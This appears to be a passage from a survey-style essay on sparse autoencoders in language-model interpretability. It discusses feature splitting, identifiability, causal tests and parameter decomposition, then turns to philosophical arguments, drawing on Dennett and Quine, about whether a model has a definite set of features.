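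Nested features, which occur only alongside others, are harder to recover. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data containing such features. None recovered the full dictionary, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The median similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was between 0.5 and 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. None of the SAEs merged the nested features either, although the lowest-loss solution does so in a case with two features. The theory of splitting and absorption describes that lowest-loss solution, but these runs suggest that training may stop at a different one. Plascencia tested only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings.

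### Do language models meet the conditions?

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a recovery theorem applies to a model's activations only if its assumptions hold there, or if another result shows that small violations are harmless. Nobody can check the assumptions directly, because they concern the unknown features. The available evidence, from SAEs and particular concepts, is mostly against the assumptions.

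Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires that k active features reconstruct each activation perfectly. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents explains about 89% of the variance at one layer of GPT-2 Small. The rest could consist of many weaker features, in which case the true k is larger, or of something that isn't a sum of directions. Nelson and colleagues prove a version that tolerates error. Under conditions on how the active directions overlap and combine, two SAEs must have similar dictionaries and similar codes, but the possible differences grow with the error and shrink to zero as it does.

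Nobody knows how many features a language model has. Chen and colleagues avoid assuming that this number is known, but only by limiting how often features occur together.

Cui and colleagues assume that features occur independently, which is false of text. Chen and colleagues require only that no two features occur together too often, but with 10,000 features their limit is well below 1%. In a strict hierarchy, the narrower feature occurs with the broader one 100% of the time. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S.

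**Enough variety of combinations.** Most combinations of ten concepts never appear in any text, so no amount of data would fully satisfy Hillar and Sommer's condition. The 2026 theory of atomic features also assumes that every combination occurs. Nelson and colleagues use a much weaker condition. Each latent must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share. For any two latents, there must also be a pair of inputs, one with each latent active, that share no latents. A latent that fired on every token would violate this, because any two inputs would share it. Strengths must also vary within each combination, which they did not do in the red-triangle example.

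**No low-rank groups.** A low-rank group is a set of features that share a space with too few dimensions, such as the 20 directions in one plane in the earlier synthetic experiment. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so one such group limits the spark of the whole dictionary to 3. The theorem then covers only data with one active direction at a time, even if all the other directions are well separated.

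Language models do have such groups. If each weekday on the circle that Engels and colleagues found counts as a separate feature, seven features share a plane, and neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of about 0.62. This may not be a serious problem, since a token rarely refers to two weekdays at once. Nelson and colleagues therefore check only directions that are likely to be active on the same inputs. For each input to Pythia-160M, they took the 80 latents with the highest scores, added up each latent's squared cosine similarities to the other 79, and averaged the totals. Random directions in 768 dimensions would score 79/768, or about 0.10, on average, and their synthetic dictionaries scored close to that. The ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.18, so by this measure the directions of latents that respond to the same input overlap almost twice as much as random ones. The measure is also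 an average, while the theorem depends on the worst cases.

### One solution to a model of the data

Even if every condition held, a uniqueness theorem would apply only to a particular dictionary size and sparsity. In the earlier example, each input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, always at the same strength, so there are nine possible activation vectors. If an analyst allows nine latents with one active at a time, Hillar and Sommer's result applies, because the nine vectors have a spark of 4, which is greater than 2. The only dictionary that fits has one latent for each combination of colour and shape, such as red triangles or blue squares.

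But we built these data from three colour directions and three shape directions. An analyst who allowed six latents, with two active at a time, could have fitted the data exactly with those directions. Many other dictionaries would fit equally well, because adding the same vector to every colour direction and subtracting it from every shape direction leaves all the sums unchanged. In this case, the assumptions that lead to a unique answer lead to the wrong one.

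Nelson and colleagues define an SAE as identifiable if independent training runs agree, whether or not the latents match anything in the model. They call this a "bare minimum" for interpretability, since two different accounts of a model's mechanism can't both be correct.

These theorems use no information about the network except its activations. If two networks had identical activations at one layer, an analyst would get the same dictionary for both, even if the later layers of one responded to colours and shapes separately and those of the other responded only to particular combinations of colour and shape.

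## Can the model's own computation show which features are real?

Activations alone can't distinguish the network that responds to colours and shapes separately (network A) from the one that responds only to combinations of them (network B), but an experiment can. If a researcher feeds each network's later layers the direction for red without any shape, network A's layers should respond and network B's should not.

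This suggests that a decomposition belongs to the model if the model's later layers use its parts. Reconstruction can't establish this, because it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and that variation can be large without affecting the output. Some causal evidence has already come up. The narrower latents for "the" favoured different next words, which suggests that the split affected the model's predictions, while removing unstable latents from GPT-2 hardly changed its predictions.

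### Training on the model's output

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into the SAE's training. Its end-to-end SAE passes its output to the rest of the model, whose weights stay fixed. The loss keeps the usual sparsity penalty but replaces the reconstruction error with a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their original values. This measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Another version also penalises differences from the original activations at every later layer.

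The researchers trained all three types on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, each with 46,080 latents, and compared SAEs that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| What the SAE has to match | Average active latents | Latents in use | Rise in GPT-2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (ordinary SAE) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

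The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents to preserve the output equally well. In the ordinary SAE, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was also 0.166 higher than in the output-only SAE and 0.04 higher than in the SAE that also matched later layers. Braun and colleagues interpret this as more splitting, since split latents usually point in similar directions, though they acknowledge that similarity doesn't show whether two latents mean different things.

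Shi and colleagues describe a case from the same study involving one direction along which GPT-2's activations vary widely. The ordinary SAE placed 593 latents around this direction, while the SAE that matched the output and later layers placed two. Replacing the activation's component along the direction with its value from another input barely changed the output, except at the first token. The ordinary SAE had therefore devoted hundreds of latents to variation that the model hardly used.

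However, end-to-end training doesn't remove the pressure to split features. In the example of mathematical prose, the narrow latents reconstruct the activations exactly, so they also preserve the model's output. The end-to-end loss includes the same sparsity penalty as the ordinary one, so it is also lower with the narrow latents. End-to-end training can discourage splits that make no difference to the output, but it can't restore a general latent that sparsity has removed.

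Matching only the output also allows more solutions, because any SAE that reconstructs the activations perfectly preserves the output, but an SAE can preserve the output while getting the activations wrong. The output-only SAEs reconstructed the activations at later layers much worse than the others, which suggests that the model was computing its usual outputs in a different way. They also learned quite different latents from different seeds, whereas the other two types were fairly consistent. The version that matched later layers avoided most of these problems, but end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as ordinary ones.

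### A task whose variables are known

If researchers already know which variables a model uses for a task, they can compare an SAE's latents with them. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) did this for indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom handed a ball to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Anna". An earlier study had traced how the model does this and identified three variables: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first in the sentence.

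Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary from these variables. For each value of a variable, such as the answer being "Anna", they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the average over all prompts. To reconstruct an activation, they added the three vectors for its prompt to the overall average. They then ran three tests:

- Sufficiency: they replaced the activations with the reconstructions and measured whether the model still preferred the right name.
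- Necessity: they removed the reconstruction, leaving the average and the reconstruction error, and measured how much of that preference disappeared.
- Control: they swapped the vector for one value with the vector for another, and compared the result with inserting an activation from a prompt that really had the other value.

The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests. TopK SAEs trained on the task's own prompts came close to it, as did Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test. Shi and colleagues point out that these SAEs took more compute to train and were tuned less, so the comparison doesn't show how good they could be.

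The order of the names has only two values, but one SAE spread it over at least ten latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common, and the sets barely overlapped. This is a clearer sign of excessive splitting than the base64 example, where the narrower latents tracked a real difference in the text. It isn't proof, because the ten latents might affect the model differently in a way the task doesn't reveal. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests whether they do.

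Makelov and colleagues also showed that an SAE's loss can favour this kind of splitting when the data contain no finer features. They considered 100-dimensional data made up of two round clusters, so the true number of features was two. A dictionary of 1,000 latents built at random had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents for every sparsity penalty up to about 7.

The quality of a supervised dictionary depends on its list of variables. Makelov and colleagues call the choice of variables a crucial modelling decision, and they tried others. One alternative set could in principle have expressed more, but it ended up approximating the vectors they already had. This is reassuring, but it comes from one task that researchers had already studied in detail, and nobody has a comparable list of variables for most of what a language model does.

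### High scores from untrained networks

When the underlying variables are unknown, researchers often rely on automatic interpretability scores. A language model writes a description of a latent from examples of where it fires, and a language model then uses the description to predict where the latent fires on new text. A high score shows that the description fits the latent, but it doesn't show that the latent is something the model has learned.

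Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average scores for random and trained transformers were similar in several of the settings tested. A random network has learned nothing, so its high scores must come from structure present before training. For example, an untrained network gives each token its own vector, and a latent that fires on a single token is easy to describe. The untrained copy of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* showed the same problem.

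Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but limited what the SAE could learn. They froze its decoder or encoder at random starting values, or kept its decoder directions close to where they began. These SAEs scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On RAVEL, a benchmark that edits latents to change a model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. So a causal test can also fail to distinguish learned directions from nearly random ones.

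Tests with a known correct answer separate trained models from random ones better. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tried to work out the positions of chess pieces from the SAE latents of a transformer trained on game records. The best SAEs scored 0.85 out of 1 on the trained model and 0.01 on a random one. Linear probes trained to find each piece directly scored 0.98, so even the best SAEs missed some of what the model represented. On the name task, SAEs with frozen random decoders also did much worse than ordinary SAEs on the control test.

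### Grouping split latents by hand

Researchers who explain a model's behaviour step by step have to deal with splitting. In the circuit-tracing method that Anthropic researchers published in 2025, transcoders replace some of the model's layers, and a graph shows how the latents active on one prompt influence each other and the output. Several latents in a graph often have related meanings, so the researchers group them by hand into nodes called supernodes. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, they group the latents related to Texas into one node. They then test the explanation by changing the activity of whole groups.

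Grouping latents makes the graphs readable, but it means that single latents are not the units of the explanation. The analyst decides which latents belong together, based on what they seem to mean and what they do in the graph. When split latents have the same effect on later layers, grouping them loses nothing. This seems true of the latents Zhang and Wang found for "the" and for possessives such as "whose", which had similar effects on the model. But grouping the latents for "the" in algebra and "the" in machine learning would hide a difference that affects the output.

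An experiment on a group of latents tests their combined contribution. If suppressing the Texas group changes the answer from "Austin", that is good evidence that the model uses something about Texas. It doesn't show that the group has the right members or that they divide the contribution in the right way, because other latents with the same combined contribution would give the same result.

Latents also leave part of the computation unexplained. Shi and colleagues report that in the main graphs from one 18-layer model, about 39% of the influence (weighted by the strength of each path) ran through error terms. The method also takes as given the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each part of the text. The researchers who applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku said they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

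### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights, which determine how it computes its outputs. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them. The early methods worked mainly on toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed about 28 million of these, leaving out the parameters that convert between tokens and vectors.

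Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. A subcomponent measures how much of one direction, v, is present in the incoming vector, and adds that amount of another direction, u, to the outgoing one. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) therefore describes such a component as a mechanism that reads and writes. The decomposition has to meet four requirements:

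- The subcomponents, together with a small remainder, add up to the original weights.
- As few subcomponents as possible matter on any one input.
- On each input, removing any combination of the subcomponents that don't matter, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each subcomponent does as little as possible.

An auxiliary network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method scales each subcomponent to a level between that estimate and 1. Some of these levels are random, and others are found by searching for the combination that damages the output most. The output should therefore stay the same whether a subcomponent with an estimate of 0 is fully on, fully off or anywhere between.

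This requirement is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose the model has a single mechanism that reads mathematical prose and writes u. A decomposition could replace it with three copies, for algebra, geometry and statistics, and mark only the relevant copy as important on each input. The output is right with the other copies off, but the method also tests it with them on, and then it is three times too large. If each copy instead has a third of the strength, the output is right with all three on, but then all three matter on every input, so splitting does not reduce the number of important components.

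Bushnaq and colleagues' main run allowed 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. When they changed the number allowed, the number in use, sparsity and accuracy all stayed nearly constant. They also found computations that crossed the architecture's divisions. One pair of subcomponents directed attention to recent tokens across several attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention in a transformer. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced that attention.

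The decomposition only partly meets the third requirement, though. In a search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some combinations therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every possible attack, but the analyst must then decide how much damage is acceptable.

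### Splitting and absorption in the weights

Parameter decomposition has its own version of splitting. Each subcomponent reads one direction and writes one direction within one weight matrix, so a mechanism that needs several directions or spans several matrices is split into pieces that someone has to regroup. Bushnaq and colleagues provided an automatic grouping method but rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

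The researchers also had to encourage some splitting, because two unrelated mechanisms can share a subcomponent if they are never needed at the same time. They saw signs of this in some runs, so they added a penalty that is larger for one frequently used subcomponent than for several rarely used ones. They are not confident that this is the best penalty, and the analyst also has to choose its weight.

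Absorption is harder to rule out. In the earlier example of a general property p and a specific property c, suppose that a weight matrix reads p and writes u, and also reads c and writes w. The obvious decomposition has one subcomponent for each property, and both matter when p and c occur together. The same weights are also the sum of one subcomponent that reads p − c and writes u and another that reads c and writes u + w.

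| Input | Correct output | Reads p − c, writes u | Reads c, writes u + w |
|---|---|---|---|
| p alone | u | u | 0 |
| p and c | u + w | 0 | u + w |

Only one subcomponent in the absorbed pair matters on each input. The other reads zero, so switching it on or off changes nothing. The absorbed pair therefore passes the ablation test, and because it is sparser than the obvious pair, it scores better on the training objective. Both pairs have the same number of subcomponents, so counting them can't reveal the problem. The advantage depends on p and c always having the same strengths. When p is twice as strong as c, both subcomponents of the absorbed pair matter.

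Nobody has yet shown how well the method works on large models. Shi and colleagues note that the largest model decomposed so far is 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the Gemma 2 models with public SAEs, and that no independent group has checked the results. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) needs less compute because it looks only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of text, so the mechanisms it finds depend on which text the analyst chooses.

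### Six levels of claim

These studies support different kinds of statement about a feature. Shi and colleagues distinguish six.

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry information about the feature | A decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder can read the feature accurately | For example, an accurate linear probe |
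| 3. Identification | The feature's direction is the right one, up to order, sign and scale | Recovery of known directions, or a uniqueness theorem whose conditions hold |
| 4. Functional substitution | The reconstruction can replace the activation | The model behaves the same after the replacement |
| 5. Causal deployment | The feature affects behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing or changing the feature has the expected effect by that route |
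| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation describes the model's computation | The explanation predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to build it |

A higher level doesn't necessarily include the lower ones. End-to-end SAEs are trained to reach level 4, and the output-only version did so without reaching level 6, because it preserved the model's answers but changed how the model computed them. The first-letter experiments reached level 5 for one latent, which represents "short" and which the model used to get that word's first letter. Parameter decomposition aims at level 6, and so far the evidence comes from toy models and one small language model.

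*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, classes automatic interpretability scores as evidence of association, not causation. The scores measure how well a description predicts when a latent fires, which doesn't show what the latent does.

Deciding whether a model has one feature for dogs or many for breeds mainly requires evidence at levels 3 and 6, but most of the evidence about SAEs is at the other four levels. Showing that a "labrador" latent affects the output provides level 5 evidence at most, because the latent could still combine a dog feature with others.

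### Why several decompositions pass the same test

Some causal tests cannot distinguish between the two dictionaries in the coloured-shapes example. The six-latent dictionary of colours and shapes and the nine-latent dictionary of combinations both reconstruct every activation exactly, so replacing the original activations with either reconstruction leaves the model's output unchanged.

Editing the latents doesn't distinguish between the dictionaries either. To turn a red triangle blue, an analyst with the six-latent dictionary switches off "red" and switches on "blue". An analyst with the nine-latent dictionary switches off "red triangle" and switches on "blue triangle". In both cases the activation changes by the blue direction minus the red direction, so the later layers receive the same vector and give the same output. Both analysts can correctly report that their latents control the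 model's behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues make the general point that an experiment can narrow the possible explanations only to an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available interventions can't distinguish. Intervening in more ways can narrow the set further. For example, feeding the later layers "red" without a shape would distinguish network A from network B. But no real input produces that activation, so the result would show how the network responds to something it never encounters.

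Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how a direction can combine a part that tracks a concept but doesn't affect the output with a part that affects the output but is normally inactive. Replacing the activation's component along this direction with its value from another input transfers the concept's signal to the inactive part. This changes the model's answer, but through a route the model doesn't use on its own.

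A failed test isn't decisive either. If a model carries the same information along two pathways, removing a feature it uses on one may change nothing, because the other still carries that information.

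## Is there a fact about which features a model has?

In the coloured-shapes example, a dictionary of six latents and one of nine passed the same reconstruction and editing tests. To decide which one lists the model's features, we need to know what a feature is, because that determines what would make a list correct.

### What the word could mean

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature. Under the broadest, a feature is any function of the input, so the analyst's choices make no difference to what counts as a feature. "Is base64" and "is base64 or mentions a dog" would both be features, and no dictionary could list a wrong one. Elhage and colleagues thought this definition missed something, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures of features.

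It is hard to say what is wrong with the mixtures "cat + car" and "cat − car", since they carry the same information as "cat" and "car". Adding them gives twice "cat", and subtracting them gives twice "car". One difference is sparsity. Suppose cats and cars each appear in 10% of inputs, independently, and strengths can be negative. A code with one unit for each has 0.20 active units on average. A code for the sum and the difference has 0.37, because both units are active whenever exactly one of the two things is present. But sparsity also favours a latent for red triangles over separate latents for red and for triangles, so choosing the sparser code excludes "cat + car" while allowing other mixtures.

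On the next definition, a feature is a property that humans can interpret, so which features a model has depends on who is interpreting it. Elhage and colleagues objected that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody understands yet. On this definition, the structure would become a feature once chemists understood it, even if AlphaFold hadn't changed.

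Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. Their example was the curve detectors that appear in many image models. They called the definition slightly circular and thought it unwise to commit to any definition too early. The definition doesn't depend on an SAE, but it makes one network's features depend on what larger networks would do. It also requires the set of features to stop changing as networks grow. If a large network had a neuron for dogs, and a larger one had neurons only for breeds, the features would depend on what size counts as "sufficiently large", much as feature splitting makes them depend on dictionary size.

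In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers also use "feature" for two things that philosophers distinguish. One is a representation's vehicle, the part of the system that does the representing, and the other is its content, the thing it represents. Two dictionaries that cover the weekday circle with eight latents and with 16 identify different vehicles but the same content, days of the week. The question of whether there is a fact about a model's features may therefore need separate answers for vehicles and content.

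### One true list

The simplest view is that the model has a definite list of features, which SAEs find with varying success. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares features to subatomic particles. Researchers can't see features directly, but posit them because they explain what the network does. Knowing every weight doesn't reveal the features, just as a complete record of a detector's readings is not a theory of particles.

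The best argument that there is a fact about which features a model has comes from superposition. As Chanin and colleagues describe the reasoning, if features are directions and only a few are active at once, an SAE should be able to recover them. SAEs then found directions that people could understand and that affected the model's output. The failures of SAEs don't refute this view, because SAEs also miss features that researchers have built into synthetic data.

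Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing for himself, criticised this view in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He separated three claims that researchers often run together:

- Networks represent some things as directions. Smith thought the evidence for this was good.
- Manipulating such directions is all that a network does.
- Each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation.

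If all three are true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model. Smith called this the strong feature hypothesis. Finding thousands of interpretable directions is evidence for the first claim, but it is little evidence for or against the other two.

One of his objections concerns what counts as a single meaning. Both "dog" and "greyhound" seem to be simple concepts, and he doubted that the world divides naturally into simple concepts for a network to copy. He compared an ever-longer catalogue to the method of a Borges character who gives every number its own name and so has no number system.

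He also pointed out that a variable can matter to a computation without corresponding to anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nobody could identify the counter by looking at which inputs activate it. A latent that does track the text may still have a different role from the one its strongest examples suggest. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that marked nouns as singular or plural in one circuit, but whose strongest activations across the whole dataset looked much more specific.

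His deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player might choose a move by consulting an internal picture of the board, but something then has to choose a move from the picture. Eventually, some mechanism has to produce the right move without consulting another picture. A network could therefore move knights correctly without having a feature for the rule.

This shows that a list of features could be incomplete, which matters to anyone hoping to understand a model by listing them. It doesn't show that the list is indefinite. A model could have exactly 40,000 explicit features along with much knowledge that no feature represents. The dog and greyhound objection is more relevant to whether the list is unique, but only if features have to match human concepts. A defender of a unique list could drop that requirement and let the network's own computation determine what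 the features are.

A commenter asked how an experiment could tell a false hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't understand. Smith answered that a structure that has a clear function but isn't a one-dimensional direction would count against the hypothesis, and gave the features found by Engels and colleagues as an example. A defender can count the whole weekday circle as one feature, but Smith thinks such changes rescue the hypothesis by making it vaguer. He also said that strong versions predict that a wide enough SAE should settle on a fixed set of features, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. The parity experiment has since shown a count levelling off in a toy model, though a stable count is weaker evidence than a stable set of features.

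In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and left "could be" out of the title. He thought the view he had criticised was by then much less common, and that SAEs were more useful for exploration than for finding a model's true variables.

### Several lists at different levels

Williams and colleagues argue that researchers see feature splitting as a problem because they assume a network has one true decomposition. Biologists don't assume this about organisms. They may treat a neuron's firing as a single event in one explanation and break it down into the opening and closing of ion channels in another. Neither level is more real, and the researcher's goal determines which is more useful. On this view, a dictionary with one base64 latent and a dictionary with three can both be right. The broad latent is enough for an analyst who wants to detect base64,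 but explaining the model's next-token predictions requires the narrower ones.

The comparison with biology is imperfect because ion channels are parts of a neuron and explain how it fires, whereas the narrower base64 latents correspond to kinds of base64 text and don't explain how the broad latent works. A closer comparison is a classification of animals, in which "dog" and "labrador" can both be correct. But classifications usually put each narrow category inside one broad category, and Bricken and colleagues found that latents merged as well as split. A latent that fires on words starting with S but skips "short" also doesn't fit into a classification at any sensible level of detail.

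Williams and colleagues would judge each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard rules out some decompositions, but it gives no reason to prefer either of the two dictionaries for coloured shapes, because both support the same interventions on real inputs.

### Features as coordinates

Perhaps the facts concern the shape of the activations, and a list of features is only a set of coordinates for describing that shape. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett quotes a comparison by the philosopher Donald Davidson that fits this view. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius. The two numbers don't conflict, and having two scales doesn't make temperature unreal.

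The evidence for this view is that SAEs often recover similar shapes even when their latents differ. Unstable latents from different runs lie in nearly the same subspace, and different types of SAE match more closely on a whole manifold than on individual latents. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar effect in linear probes, which can find different directions for the same concept when trained on different data. If the concept occupies a subspace of several dimensions, each direction is a valid but incomplete view of it.

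However, some of the geometry depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that we could apply a random linear transformation to a network's word embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, and the network would behave identically. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If we multiply the second coordinate of every activation by three, and the next weights divide it by three, the directions become (1, 0) and (0.8, 1.8), with a similarity of 0.41. At the usual threshold of 0.7, the two directions match in the original network but not in the rescaled one, although both networks compute the same thing. Normalisation steps in modern transformers rule out most such changes, so this is less of a problem in practice.

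The more serious difficulty is that two networks can have identical activations and use them differently, like networks A and B in the coloured-shapes example. Coordinates alone are therefore not enough to understand how a model computes.

### Features as tools

Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's latents as a pragmatically useful decomposition, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, but neither group denies that models have features. A more pragmatic view is that we don't need to settle whether there is a fact about which features a model has. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who recommend judging interpretability methods by their success on test tasks chosen to represent the real goal.

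There are good reasons for this view. Reconstruction error and interpretability scores have been poor guides to what a model has learned, whereas researchers can measure success on a task directly. Two analysts can also both succeed with different dictionaries, without either having to show that the other is wrong.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. SAE-based classifiers, for example, can fail when the kind of text changes. An analyst who only wants ideas to investigate can ignore this, but one who plans to rely on a latent in new conditions is assuming that something about the model will stay the same. That assumption makes it hard to stay neutral about whether the latent reflects a fact about the model.

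### From variation to relativity

The variation reported in earlier sections seems to support the conclusion that features are analysis-relative, meaning that claims about them are true only given a choice of method, size or purpose. Written out, the argument is:

1. The latents that an SAE finds change with its size, type and seed.
2. The resulting lists are rivals, so at most one of them can be the model's list of features.
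3. Nothing about the model favours any one list.
4. If the model had a definite list of features, something about the model would favour that list.
5. Therefore, the model has no definite list of features.

Premise 1 is true of only some latents. In the GPT-2 experiment with 96 seeds, about half of the latents recurred in nearly every run. Variation among the rest can't show that the recurring ones are relative too.

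Premise 2 is weakest when the dictionaries differ in size. A larger dictionary may only draw finer distinctions, such as "labrador" instead of "dog", and then the two lists of features aren't rivals. They become rivals only if the analyst also claims that each list is complete or that its features are indivisible. Some differences, such as absorption, are errors in the dictionary and aren't evidence against the existence of a list.

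Premise 3 is the one to test by comparing types of SAE. The types differ partly in what they assume about how features are arranged, and the activations can provide evidence against an assumption. For example, if a model put three concepts in the same direction at different distances from the origin, a TopK SAE couldn't separate them, which would be evidence for any method that could. Where two types fit equally well, the activations don't determine which is right, and premise 3 can be true only if the model's computation doesn't determine it either.

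Variation with the seed also occurs when a definite list of features exists, though it seems the most damaging kind of variation because no seed is more correct than another. In one synthetic experiment, dictionaries from different seeds resembled the true features much more closely than they resembled each other. Somebody who saw only those dictionaries could have made the same argument and reached a false conclusion. Premise 3 was false in that case, because the process that generated the data favoured one list. Seed variation shows that a single run is poor evidence for a particular feature, which is a much weaker claim than 5.

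Premise 4 is close to true by definition, although under the definition Elhage and colleagues preferred, the deciding facts would be about larger networks. So the argument depends mainly on premise 3, which is a claim about every possible list of features, including lists no SAE has found, and about every fact that could count in a list's favour. Disagreement among a collection of SAEs can't establish a claim that broad.

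### Two observers and the noise

Dennett gives a reason why premise 3 might sometimes be true. He asks us to imagine printing 900 black and white dots in a pattern of evenly spaced bars, then changing some of the dots at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

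Two observers, Jones and Brown, may then see different patterns in the same dots. Jones uses the bars and accepts many errors. Brown finds some regularity in what Jones calls noise, and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong on only 5% of dots. If Jones is wrong on 25% and the errors have no further pattern, listing them takes about 730 bits for Jones and 258 for Brown. For an exact copy, Brown's rule therefore saves space only if stating it takes less than about 470 bits more than stating Jones's. If an approximate copy is good enough, Jones may prefer his simpler rule, and if both use their rules to bet on the next dot, both can get rich. Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling one of them wrong.

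An SAE's reconstruction error corresponds to the noise. The smallest GPT-2 dictionary needs about half as many bits per token as the largest but has more than twice the error. Someone using the smallest dictionary is in Jones's position, and someone using the largest is in Brown's. The activations don't determine how much error to accept.

Some dictionaries are still better than others. Dennett considers shortening messages by giving every possible picture its own name, but there are so many possible pictures that a name takes 900 bits, which compresses nothing. A dictionary with one latent for every activation vector fails in the same way, and Smith makes a similar point about the limit of very wide SAEs. Dennett also distinguishes his position from the view that patterns exist only in the eye of the beholder, writing that astrologers see elaborate patterns but nobody gets rich by betting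 on them.

Dennett gives another example that applies to SAEs. One process makes a picture of sharp bars by printing the bars and then adding noise. Another makes much the same picture by scattering dots smoothly around five centres and repeatedly applying a filter that increases contrast, although no sharp bars existed beforehand. Similarly, when an SAE tiles a circle, its latents switch on and off at definite boundaries that come from the SAE's firing rule. Dennett thinks it can be reasonable to describe both pictures as bars, even for someone who knows how each was made. That is reasonable for predicting dots, but an analyst who plans to edit the model needs to know which kind of process produced the pattern.

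Other philosophers have wanted a stricter test. Millhouse (2021) proposes measuring how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern, and argues that a short program can provide that interpretation when the pattern is really there. For SAEs, this test would count the length of the encoder against a dictionary, so the benefit of each extra latent would have to outweigh the length it adds. The test would narrow the range of good dictionaries, but the analyst would still have to decide how faithful the interpretation must be.

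Unlike the dots that Dennett's observers look at, a language model has itself learned patterns from text. Gładziejewski (2025) argues in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that people's learning about the world can be understood as extracting real patterns from sensory data. If the same is true of language models, training selects patterns in text, and the analyst then selects patterns in the model when describing it. The analyst's freedom in describing the model doesn't imply that the model's own way of dividing text is indefinite. But the analyst can learn how the model divides text only by describing the model, so the two selections are hard to separate in practice.

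### Can experiments settle a translation?

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued for a more radical kind of indeterminacy. He imagined a translator meeting a speaker of an unknown language, who says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The translator can point at things, ask "gavagai?" and note whether the speaker agrees. All the answers fit both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine claims that there is no fact about which translation is right, rather than that the right one is hard to find. In *Quine's Indeterminacy*, George writes that, as a consequence, if one translation is correct, many are equally correct.

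The two dictionaries for coloured shapes resemble the two translations. Whenever the "red triangle" latent is active in one dictionary, the "red" and "triangle" latents are active in the other, and no real input distinguishes the two dictionaries. But unlike Quine's translator, researchers can open the network and give its later layers "red" without a shape. Joshi and colleagues make the same point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

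Intervening can distinguish explanations that ordinary behaviour can't, which weakens the analogy but doesn't remove it. Quine held that a question has no answer if all the physical facts together don't determine one. For a neural network, we have all the relevant facts, its weights and architecture, and we can find decompositions that these facts don't decide between.

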